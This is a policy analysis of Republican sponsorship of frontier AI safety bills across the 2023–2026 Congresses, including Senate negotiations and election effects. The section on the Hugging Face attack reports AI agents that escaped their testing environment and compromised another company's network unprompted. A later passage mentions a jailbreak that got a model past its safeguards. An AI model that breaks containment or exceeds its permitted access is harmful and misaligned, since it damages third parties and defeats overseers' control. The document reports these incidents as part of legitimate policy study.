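The White House shared much of Cruz's outlook. When Obernolte and Trahan released their draft, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) noted that the administration had been skeptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies.

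Republican sponsors reply that their bills are narrow. Franklin said the FRONTIER Act would cover only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and would spare startups "unnecessary federal red tape". This answers the objection for most startups, which will never train a model above 10^26 operations. It is a weaker answer to the worry about slowing the leading companies, which would face the audits and continuing assessments. On that point, Obernolte replies that clear national rules are useful to developers.

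Hawley is partly right to call his bill modest, since the Energy Department could not fail a model. But Ball's phrase is partly fair too, because a test with no deadline could delay a release without a formal veto.

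## Did the sponsors of 2023–2024 come back after January 2025?

Of the 14 Republicans known by name to have signed a frontier AI safety bill in the 118th Congress, only Marsha Blackburn, Todd Young and Jay Obernolte signed another in the 119th. Mitt Romney is the only one of the 14 who had left Congress. The number of Republican signers is similar for the two Congresses because up to 11 others signed for the first time in the 119th.

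### What changed in January 2025

President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. That order had required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report their safety tests to the government. Three days later, Trump issued his own order, available on Counsel Stack, which made it federal policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. The plan, released in July, favored innovation over guardrails, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*.

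In the Senate, John Thune became majority leader and Ted Cruz took over the Commerce Committee from Maria Cantwell. Cruz's new position mattered more to these bills, because seven of the 11 Senate bills counted across the two Congresses went to Commerce. In the House, Brian Babin of Texas replaced Frank Lucas as chairman of the Science Committee. Brett Guthrie of Kentucky became chairman of Energy and Commerce after Cathy McMorris Rodgers retired.

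The Senate Commerce Committee's Republican members changed much less than its leadership. A September 2025 roster in the committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2025) lists Thune, Roger Wicker, Jerry Moran, Blackburn, Young and Ted Budd, who had all sponsored or cosponsored a bill in the previous Congress and were as well placed to do so again.

In June 2025 the AI Safety Institute became CAISI, so any bill to write it into law needed new text.

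### Member by member

The table groups signers from the 118th Congress by what they signed in the 119th. A later bill is "comparable" if it meets the inclusion rule for frontier AI safety bills.

| Republican | Signed in 2023–2024 | Signed in 2025–2026 | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romney | S. 5616 | Retired January 2025 | Left Congress |
| Obernolte | H.R. 9497, H.R. 9720 | H.R. 3460, H.R. 9363, H.R. 9925, H.R. 9914 | Similar or stronger |
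| Blackburn | S. 3162, S. 4178 | S. 1792, S. 2938, S. 3952 | Similar or stronger |
| Young | S. 4178 | S. 3952 | Similar or stronger |
| Thune | S. 3162, S. 3312 | None known; negotiated over a new S. 3312 | Nothing comparable |
| Wicker | S. 3312, S. 4178 | A nonbinding resolution on AI dominance | Nothing comparable |
| Capito | S. 3312, S. 4769 | A bill on AI scams | Nothing comparable |
| Lummis | S. 3312 | S. 2081, on developers' liability | Nothing comparable |
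| Risch | S. 3162 | None known | Nothing comparable |
| Rounds | S. 4178 | None known | Nothing comparable |
| Budd | S. 2346, S. 2399 | None known | Nothing comparable |
| Jerry Moran | S. 5616 | None known | Nothing comparable |
| Lucas | H.R. 9497 | None known | Nothing comparable |
| Crenshaw | H.R. 4702 | None known | Nothing comparable |
| One or two unnamed cosponsors | H.R. 9497 | Unknown | Unknown |

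No member falls into the fourth possible group, those who returned to support a weaker bill. Cynthia Lummis comes closest, but her S. 2081 rewards developers with legal immunity, so it is not simply a milder version of the reporting bill she signed onto before. Shelley Moore Capito's bill on AI scams, listed in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker*, concerns fraud, not model testing.

| Assumption | Return rate, all signers | Return rate, those still in office |
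|---|---|---|
| Named signers only | 3 of 14 (21%) | 3 of 13 (23%) |
| Two unnamed cosponsors added, neither returning | 3 of 16 (19%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Two unnamed cosponsors added, both returning | 5 of 16 (31%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Named signers only, with Thune, Risch and Capito also returning | 6 of 14 (43%) | 6 of 13 (46%) |

Leaving out Romney raises the rate by only two percentage points, so his retirement explains almost none of the drop. The second and third rows assume that both unnamed cosponsors kept their seats.

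The last row allows for bills that may be missing from the tally. LegiPlex, a bill-tracking site, matches the TEST AI Act (S. 3162), which Thune, Jim Risch and Blackburn all signed, with a 2025 bill, S. 1633. This count does not include the signers of S. 1633. Capito could also have signed a new version of her VET AI Act (S. 4769), although none is known. Even if all three senators returned, more than half of the 2023–2024 sponsors still in office did not.

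The three Republicans who came back had signed only voluntary bills in 2023–2024. None of the six who had signed a bill with enforceable duties (Thune, Wicker, Capito, Lummis, Romney and Jerry Moran) is known to have signed a comparable bill afterward. Republican support for binding bills in 2025–2026 came from members new to the tally and from Blackburn and Obernolte, who had previously signed only voluntary ones.

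### Which bills came back?

The intervals below run from the first introduction or publication to the introduction of the successor.

| Earlier proposal | Successor | Months | Change in wording | Change in powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEST AI Act (S. 3162), October 2023 | Probably S. 1633, 2025 | About 18 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Hawley–Blumenthal framework, September 2023 | S. 2938, September 2025 | 24 | From "licensing" to "risk evaluation" | Compulsory testing; licensing left for later |
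| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178), April 2024 | S. 3952, February 2026 | 22 | From AI Safety Institute to CAISI | Still voluntary |
| AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497), September 2024 | H.R. 9363, June 2026 | About 21 | From "reliability" to "security" | Still no duties on developers |
| AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (H.R. 9720), September 2024 | H.R. 9333, June 2026 | About 21 | "Flaw" added to the title | From a study of reporting to a database |
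| Thune's bill (S. 3312), November 2023 | None by late September 2026 | More than 34 | – | – |
| Romney's bill (S. 5616), December 2024 | None known | – | – | – |
| Biological-threat bills (S. 2346, S. 2399, H.R. 4702) and VET AI Act (S. 4769) | None known | – | – | – |

The date for S. 1633 is an estimate based on its number, which is slightly lower than that of a bill introduced on May 15, 2025. The dates for the two House successors are also estimates.

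Frontier safety bills returned slowly even when their sponsors were keen on AI legislation. In March 2025, Obernolte reintroduced the CREATE AI Act, which would give academics and small businesses access to computing and other research tools. He promised that it would "drive innovation" and strengthen the workforce, according to FedScoop. His bill for a federal AI center did not return until June 2026. The CREATE AI Act offered public money for research, so it was much easier to fit into the new president's program than the AI center bill, which concerned government scrutiny of models.

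The names of proposed offices also changed from "safety" to "security." Romney's bill would have created an Under Secretary of Commerce for Artificial Intelligence Safety, while Obernolte's FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would create an under secretary for AI security. His H.R. 9363 would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping its initials. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders show that the new wording did not always mean weaker powers.

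**S. 3312 was not reintroduced in 2025.** LegiPlex's page for S. 2081, Lummis's liability bill (the *RISE Act of 2025*), does list S. 3312 under "Previously Filed As." But the same list includes bills on pipelines, weather forecasting and plastics recycling, so it looks like an automated match on words in the titles, not a record of reintroduction.

All six original signers of S. 3312 sat on the Commerce Committee (Office of Senator John Thune, *Thune, Klobuchar Lead Commerce Committee Colleagues in Introducing Bipartisan AI Bill*, 2023). Thune then became Senate majority leader, with control of the Senate's schedule, so a lack of influence does not explain why the bill was not reintroduced in 2025. He was negotiating over a revised version in September 2026, but *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on September 29 that it was unclear whether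 senators could introduce a bill before the election.

### Romney's bill without Romney

The day after Romney introduced his bill, the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) urged the 119th Congress to "build on this momentum" and called the proposal a blueprint for 2025.

Neither Jerry Moran nor anyone else is known to have reintroduced S. 5616. A new bill could contain its text under another title, but no Republican bill in the 2025–2026 tally would let an official reject a model because of its results in a routine pre-release test. That was the strictest power in any earlier Republican-sponsored bill.

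Romney's retirement does not fully explain this. The bill's four other signers, Moran, Jack Reed, Angus King and Maggie Hassan, were still senators in 2025. Moran was the obvious new lead because he was the only Republican left, belonged to the new majority and sat on the committee that would consider the bill. John Curtis, who won Romney's seat in Utah, joined the same committee, but he did not sign any counted bill either.

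The other three senators did not reintroduce the bill either, which complicates a partisan explanation. None of them is a Republican, so none had a president of their own party to protect. They may have thought the bill was pointless without a Republican lead in a Republican Senate, in which case Moran's choice still decided the outcome. But their inaction shows that a bill can lapse even when its supporters haven't turned against it.

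The bill had also tried to fill a gap in federal power. The findings in the Senate text cite testimony from a September 2023 hearing that the government "may lack authorities to adequately respond" to extreme risks from frontier models. Trump widened that gap when he revoked Biden's reporting rules a month after the bill's introduction. This strengthened the case for a statute at about the time the bill lost its sponsor.

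In November 2025, Chris Coons (D-Delaware) and Tom Cotton (R-Arkansas) introduced a similarly named resolution on preserving America's "dominance" in AI. BillTrack50 lists Wicker among its six sponsors. The resolution creates no review office. In his office's *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America's artificial intelligence dominance* (2025), Coons presented it as a response to the danger of China leaping ahead.

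### Those who continued

Young and Blackburn reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act almost 14 months into the new Congress. Both had backed the AI Safety Institute before it was renamed. *Commerce Committee Passes Blackburn, Cantwell, Young Bipartisan Bill* (2024), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, listed the institute's authorization among the earlier bill's main provisions. Wicker joined that bill after its introduction and was not an original signer of the new one.

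The new bill kept a good deal of safety work despite its softer language. According to MeriTalk, it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop tools for attacking and defending AI systems in tests, along with standards for detecting synthetic content. It also calls for a review of federal regulations that may hold back AI. A Republican could therefore present it as both a safety measure and a deregulatory one.

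Young and Cantwell had sponsored legislation for the National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts. The committee had held no public meeting since Trump took office, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*. Its example suggests that Congress can keep an office in existence by statute, but an administration may still not use it.

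Blackburn went further than Young. By joining Hawley's S. 2938, she moved from voluntary standards to compulsory testing while Republicans held the White House.

**Hawley** is not part of the return rate because his 2023 framework was never a bill. Counting him as an earlier supporter would raise the rate among named members still in office to four of 14 (29 percent). He took two years to turn the framework into legislation, and S. 2938 left the framework's central demand, a licensing requirement, as an option for later.

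**Obernolte** changed the most. In 2024 he sponsored a bill to create a center that would evaluate AI without imposing duties on companies, and in early 2026 he was still planning a bill to write CAISI into law. By July he had also introduced the FRONTIER Act, which provides for audits and emergency orders.

Obernolte kept pursuing the first idea alongside the second. Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the June 2026 draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees if introduced as one bill, so Obernolte and Lori Trahan split it into 11. This let the Science Committee approve research and standards measures while the FRONTIER Act waited in Energy and Commerce. Obernolte told an industry conference in September that it was "a frustratingly slow process".

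### Does silence mean opposition?

A member who didn't sponsor a bill may oppose it, be waiting for a better one, or never have been asked. The 10 Republicans in the "nothing comparable" group probably didn't all have the same reason.

Thune is the clearest example of why failing to sign a bill should not be treated as opposition. He signed no bill in the tally for 2025–2026, but Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) quotes him telling reporters in September 2026 that Congress could put guardrails around the gravest threats without hurting America's position in the AI race. A majority leader also has a reason to keep his name off a bill until he has an agreement he can pass.

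Many of the others had no known new version of their old bill to cosponsor. Budd and Dan Crenshaw had worked on biological threats, Lummis on Thune's reporting bill, and Jerry Moran on Romney's review office. They could have written new versions themselves, but not doing so is weaker evidence of opposition than declining to cosponsor an existing bill.

Wicker and Mike Rounds did have a successor bill they could support, S. 3952. But they joined the 2024 version only after its introduction, and the U.S. Senate list for the new version dates from the day it was introduced, so it would not show whether they joined later. Two of the four Republicans and two of the four Democrats on GovInfo's final list for the 2024 bill backed the new version at its introduction. These equal rates give no sign that having a Republican president drove away Republicans in particular.

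Lucas lost the Science Committee chairmanship between the two versions of the House bill. He had sponsored the first version with the committee's senior Democrat, and may have done so because he was chairman. His absence from the sponsors of the 2026 version is weak evidence of Republican resistance, since the committee approved that version unanimously.

Jerry Moran's case is better evidence of reluctance. He had supported federal power to block a model's release, yet he did not cosponsor S. 2938, which was weaker on that point and went to his own committee. But he could have rejected the wider purposes of Hawley's bill, such as protecting labor markets, and still favored testing models for biological weapons risks.

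Some Republicans may have lost their original reason to sponsor a bill. A member who had backed S. 3312 mainly to restrain Biden's agencies no longer needed it once Trump revoked Biden's order. That member's earlier support would be a poor measure of concern about frontier AI, and their later silence wouldn't mean they had changed their mind.

Signing on to an AI safety bill is also politically riskier for Republicans when the president is from their own party. The administration has opposed binding AI safety mandates, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, so a Republican who signs on to one publicly disagrees with the White House and backs a bill the president may veto. A voluntary bill is less risky, especially if it uses the administration's own name for the testing center. This difference in risk is consistent with Young's return and the absence of all six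 earlier supporters of binding duties, but the risk did not stop Hawley, Blackburn or Obernolte.

Some Republicans may also have held off because they expected the White House to send Congress a proposal, and they could wait for it without opposing federal rules. MeriTalk reported that after Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, Republican lawmakers were working with the administration on a national framework. This explanation fits the winter of 2025–2026 best. It is weaker for most of 2025, before the order, and for the period after March 2026, when the White House had made its request and members could see how little regulation it wanted.

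## How far did Republican leaders commit themselves in 2026?

Republican leaders negotiated a frontier AI safety bill in 2026 but did not sponsor one. In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz were working with Amy Klobuchar (D-Minnesota) on rules that might have let the government stop the release of a dangerous model. There is no record that the three had introduced a bill by December 4, a month after Democrats won both chambers of the next Congress.

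### Voluntary review and a compulsory order

The White House acted before the Senate, directing agencies in Executive Order 14409, dated June 2, 2026, to write a framework under which developers could give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. A developer could decline the review and still release its model. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

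The White House shared an outline of the review with a handful of technology companies in August but had not published the details by September 10. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that more than two dozen advocates from the left and the right asked for the details, and that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to get them.

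The administration also used compulsion. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours. The department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30.

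This account comes from a letter that five Democratic senators sent the administration in August, published in *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026). The senators complained that the department had cited an undisclosed security concern, later described as a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting a model past its safeguards. They are critics of the president, but the episode suggests that the White House objected more to permanent rules than to federal power over individual models. Thune and Cruz could therefore have presented a statute to other Republicans partly as a limit on that power. The FRONTIER Act's section on emergency orders already tries to set such a limit.

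### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking. According to the Democratic senators' letter, the models escaped their testing environment and compromised another company's network, though nobody had told them to.

House members already working on AI responded first. Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) that month. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and could order a shutdown after an incident. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, twice the maximum in the FRONTIER Act.

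The bill might not have covered the attack that preceded it. It applies to systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were running in a test and used an unreleased model. The bill also covers a system only if its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, so a newly released model could be exempt at first.

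In August another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, tried to use the attack to speed up the FRONTIER Act, which he had cosponsored. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that he wanted a committee vote in September and hoped to add language to the bill on containing models.

Josh Hawley went further than most Republicans. He told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that a Senate subcommittee planned to investigate the attack, and gave him until October 1 to answer 16 questions. LaCasse quotes Hawley calling the test "reckless". Hawley had been sponsoring a testing bill since 2025, so the attack gave him a new argument for a position he already held.

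The attack is a weaker explanation for the talks among Senate leaders. Cruz had scheduled a Commerce Committee markup, a session to amend and vote on bills, to take place before the August recess. He canceled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety, according to Stan. So the committee went into recess without acting on AI safety, even though OpenAI had already accepted responsibility for the attack.

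Unnamed people with knowledge of the talks told Semafor that the senators were motivated largely by a later event, the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction. Companies were also pushing for legislation. On September 9, OpenAI emailed congressional offices urging them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation". Its public requests included mandatory national requirements, so a Republican could support some regulation without opposing the whole industry.

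The attack probably still mattered, because it made Coxon's warning harder to dismiss. But Thune and Klobuchar had been working on AI legislation since 2023, and no single event in 2026 can explain why they returned to it.

### The Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. Semafor's sources believed the bill was the only realistic chance of passing AI safety legislation before the midterm elections.

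Reuters reported the terms a day later, citing two Senate aides, a lobbyist involved in the talks and another person familiar with them. None of the terms in this table comes from a senator's public statement.

| Term under discussion | Who described it |
|---|---|
| Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks | Two Senate aides |
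| The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable precautions | A Senate aide and a lobbyist |
| The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court | Reuters' unnamed sources |
| Federal law would override state AI laws, to an extent not yet clear | Reuters' unnamed sources |
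| Companies would be legally responsible for reducing the harm their models cause | Politico's unnamed sources |

Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) includes the detail about the commerce secretary, and WLRN's summary of pending bills includes the detail from Politico. Stan adds that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Using government experts as auditors would give officials direct knowledge of the models, while leaving the tests to companies or private auditors would require fewer new federal staff.

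A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid causing harm. It can adapt to new technology because Congress does not have to list every test. But a developer may not know whether its precautions were reasonable until an official or a court reviews them.

The power to block a release would have made the bill comparable to Mitt Romney's S. 5616, the strictest bill that any Republican had sponsored. Romney's bill would have let a rejected developer appeal to the commerce secretary. The 2026 proposal would let the developer go to court, which would protect it better from a hostile administration but could also delay a final decision. The senators were still discussing how much power the government should have.

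On the record, the senators said much less:

- **Cruz** wrote on X that he was working with Klobuchar and Thune on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. He also said his committee might hold a markup.
- **Klobuchar** promised "commonsense guardrails" and said any agreement must make developers work with government experts to verify and test models.
- **Thune** said only that guardrails against the gravest threats need not hurt America's position in the AI race.

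These statements confirm that the talks took place and concerned catastrophic risk. They do not commit either Republican to a duty of care or a power to block releases. The aides probably knew the drafts well, and two of them described the duty of care, but people also leak a proposal to test reactions or to stop it. A term may also be under discussion even though only the other side wants it.

Cruz's public description was also narrower than the problem that had alarmed Congress over the summer. The Hugging Face attack involved hacking and a loss of control, with no biological or nuclear threat. If the final bill had covered only the dangers he named, it might not have applied to a similar attack.

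### What advocacy groups wanted

Twenty organizations and five individuals wrote to Thune and Chuck Schumer on September 16 with their minimum conditions for a bill. The signers included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies, a research group that favors conservative family policy. ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, published the letter. It makes three main demands:

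- The government, not AI companies, must set binding and enforceable safety standards.
- Independent auditors must examine advanced models, and developers must not be able to refuse.
- Federal law must set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

A duty of care alone would not meet the first demand, because each company would initially decide what precautions were reasonable. The commerce secretary would have to turn the duty into specific standards. Klobuchar's condition on testing was closer to the second demand, but the groups wanted auditors to examine how companies develop AI as well as the finished models.

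The third demand conflicted with the reported override of state laws. The letter specifically opposed trading strong state laws for weaker federal standards. Cruz had wanted preemption since 2025 and might not have supported a bill without it, but including it risked losing the support of these groups and the Democrats who listened to them.

House leaders faced similar pressure that day when Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) and Don Beyer (D-Virginia) led a bipartisan appeal for them to act on AI immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

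### Trump, Johnson and the White House accord

Trump publicly rejected the main argument for a bill while the senators were negotiating. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. Two days later Trump asked on Truth Social when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that could bankrupt them. He also called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", WLRN reported.

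These posts made it riskier for a Republican senator to sign on to a bill, because the senator would be supporting binding rules just after the president had ridiculed the case for them. But Trump did not threaten in the posts to veto a particular bill, and he might have found Cruz's focus on biological and nuclear threats easier to accept than a focus on AI taking over.

Speaker Mike Johnson objected to the timing, saying on NBC's *Meet the Press* on September 13 that AI legislation couldn't be rushed. The House had only the week of September 14 left before it broke until after the election. Even if the senators had introduced their bill that week, the House would have had almost no chance to pass it before November. Johnson had not ruled out legislation, but he had not offered a date for a vote.

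On September 29, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A statute might have required some of the same oversight, but NDTV Profit reported that the accord is legally unenforceable. Trump called it "morally binding".

That same day, Everett and Gold reported that the Senate talks had stalled. The accord was too recent to have caused the stall, but it gave Republicans another reason to wait, since they could point to it as progress.

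### No bill, and an uncertain place in the defense bill

The talks had produced no known bill by early December, so Thune and Cruz still had nothing to sponsor. In late November, Cruz was talking about agreement in the next Congress. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a November 18 forecast by the law firm Crowell & Moring, named chip export limits as the AI measure that Congress might pass before the end of the year.

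Jim Banks (R-Indiana) and Adam Schiff (D-California) also filed their antitrust exemption for AI safety cooperation as Amendment 6561 to S. 4784, the Senate version of the annual defense bill. The Congressional Record shows that the amendment was "ordered to lie on the table", which means senators could call it up later but had not added it to the bill.

In early December, it was still unclear whether the exemption was already in the bill, as Bloomberg's unnamed source had claimed in September. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported at the time that negotiators had not yet released the final text. The article mentions no provision on frontier-model safety, but it is about chips, so the omission doesn't show whether the exemption survived.

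Leaders of both parties did agree to add three chip export bills to the package. The bills would restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China and require a way to track chips sent abroad. According to Lau and colleagues, Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott (R-South Carolina) gave the last approval needed.

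The chip bills, which are not counted in the tally, would cost Nvidia potential sales and impose new requirements on its products. Republican leaders were therefore willing to restrict a leading American AI company to keep technology from China, but they had not shown the same willingness to restrict AI developers for the sake of safety.

The chip bills also moved faster because lawmakers had worked on them for months, while the Senate safety bill had no public text. In November, a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset gave supporters of export controls new momentum.

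### What the elections did to the sponsors

Democrats won both chambers in the November 3 elections and will control them when the new Congress begins in January 2027 (AP, *Democrats win the US House and Senate*). By December 1 they had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44.

None of the five Republican senators counted for 2025–2026 lost a seat. Chuck Grassley, Hawley, Todd Young, Banks and Marsha Blackburn were all in the middle of six-year terms. But Blackburn had announced in 2025 that she was running for governor of Tennessee, and she would leave the Senate if she won.

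Early coverage reported that Republican senators Roger Marshall of Kansas, Jon Husted of Ohio, Darline Graham of South Carolina and Susan Collins of Maine had been defeated. None of them is in the tally for either Congress. Four senators who signed bills in 2023–2024 (Shelley Moore Capito, Cynthia Lummis, Jim Risch and Mike Rounds) held seats that were up for election. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) listed seven states where Republicans had lost a seat by November 4, and these four senators' states were not on the list. The final margin implies that Republicans lost two more seats, which Lau and colleagues do not identify.

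In the November election, Republicans also lost the Texas Senate seat held by John Cornyn, who had cosponsored Rob Portman's 2022 catastrophic-risk bill. Ken Paxton, rather than Cornyn, was the party's nominee, and he lost to Democrat James Talarico, according to CityNews' *Democrats win U.S. Senate, ending Republican dominance* (2026).

The election's effect on the nine House Republicans in the tally is less certain. None is listed as defeated in the reports cited here, but those reports name only a few of the dozens of Republicans who lost seats. At least one of the nine, Nathaniel Moran, was preparing to do more work on AI safety. In November he became a co-chair of the new House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which already had more than two dozen members, according to Lau and colleagues.

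The remaining Republican sponsors will have less power to advance their bills because the party lost its Senate majority. Grassley's whistleblower bill would have to start again, and Bernie Sanders (I-Vermont) expects to chair the committee that handled it. Thune will no longer schedule Senate votes, and Cruz will no longer run the Commerce Committee.

Republican votes will still matter because most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so a united Democratic majority would need at least four Republicans. Four senators in the 2025–2026 tally other than Blackburn could supply those votes. But Young and Banks signed onto only bills with voluntary measures, so they may not support binding rules.

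Overriding a presidential veto would be much harder. If every member voted, 56 Democratic senators would need 11 Republicans to join them, and 259 House Democrats would need 31. Eleven is more than twice the number of Republican senators who signed a counted bill in 2025–2026, and 31 is more than three times the number of House Republicans counted at the end of July. NPR reports that, before the election, Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won, but added that they would "probably make deals".

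### The November bills

Trahan's November rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would add reporting and audit rules and let states keep stricter laws. It had no bill text by November 26, and Jay Obernolte had not endorsed it by December 1. He is the formal sponsor of H.R. 9925, so Trahan cannot replace its text herself. She would have to introduce a new bill or persuade a committee to amend the existing one. The existing bill will lapse in January, and Obernolte, Erin Houchin and Scott Franklin will then have to decide whether to sign on to any replacement.

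Lieu was drafting his own testing and auditing bill, which would also set a federal minimum that states could exceed. House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, on November 18. He still hoped to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the end of the year, but it remained in the Republican-run Homeland Security Committee.

Republicans on that committee had other priorities. In November they promoted four bills on AI and cybersecurity, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. One would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, but the board could not regulate companies or enforce rules. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino (R-New York), said the bills supported the administration's work.

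Mike Lawler (R-New York), who is outside the leadership, made a much stronger commitment on November 10, when he joined Josh Gottheimer (D-New Jersey) in introducing the American AI Security Act. The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release. The agency would test whether a model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, according to MeriTalk.

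The agency would have 30 days for its review and could take 30 more. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release, but could proceed with the release if the government missed its deadline. That deadline addresses a weakness in Hawley's bill, which sets no time limit for tests.

The bill meets the inclusion rule and raises the 2025–2026 total to at least 15 Republicans, ten of them in the House. It is also the closest known successor to Romney's proposal, because a government review could delay a release or impose conditions on it. Lawler had announced a bill on voluntary guidelines for AI agents two months before he and a Democrat sponsored this one, which makes tests mandatory. His party had lost its majority a week earlier, and Thune and Cruz still had no bill.

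### Cruz and the proposed select committee

In November, John Hickenlooper (D-Colorado) proposed a Senate select committee on AI to bring together work now divided among several committees. Cruz said that taking the issue away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Cruz also said he hoped both parties would find common ground on "addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress (*Senator proposes select committee on AI*, Associated Press, via WFTV).

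Cruz's opposition to the committee is weak evidence that he opposes regulation. Senators often protect their committees' authority, and some incoming Democratic chairs were also cautious about the idea. His hope for an agreement is better evidence of his position because he repeated it after the election, when the campaign-season deadline had passed. But he expressed that hope without naming any rule he would accept.

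### What negotiating without sponsoring shows

Sponsoring a bill commits a member to a particular text, while a member who is only negotiating has committed to nothing beyond more discussion and can easily drop out without a public record of what changed. Cruz and Thune would also be less exposed to the punishment that Bernhard and Sulkin found for members who broke cosponsorship commitments, because other senators could not point to a text that either man had promised to support.

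Cosponsorship is an incomplete measure of a party leader's commitment, however. Thune could have helped a safety bill more by scheduling a vote than by cosponsoring it, and Cruz could have helped more by holding a markup. How they used those powers is a better measure.

A crowded calendar cannot fully explain the lack of action on frontier safety. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill Capito had helped introduce on federal permits and data center energy costs. Leaders were also making room for chip controls in the defense bill. Those bills, however, had text that senators could vote on.

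Republicans may not be solely responsible for the missing bill text. Klobuchar had not introduced a bill either, and after November 3 Democrats had a reason to wait for a majority that would give them more control over its terms. The parties also disagreed on who should test models, which a public promise to cooperate could not settle alone.

Delay has risks for Republicans too. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar (D-Texas) introduced bills in September that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department was staffed and had written safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who helped introduce the House bill, wants the new majority to make a pause a first-day priority. The president would probably veto such a bill, but Republicans who wanted a milder law may have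 had a better chance to shape one in September than they will in January.

In September 2025, Cruz proposed waivers from existing federal rules. If the aides' account is accurate, in September 2026 he was discussing a bill that could keep a model off the market, which would be a larger change than most of the signatures in the tally represent. But the public evidence supports only a smaller change, from a framework without a program for catastrophic risk to a stated wish for bipartisan action on that risk.
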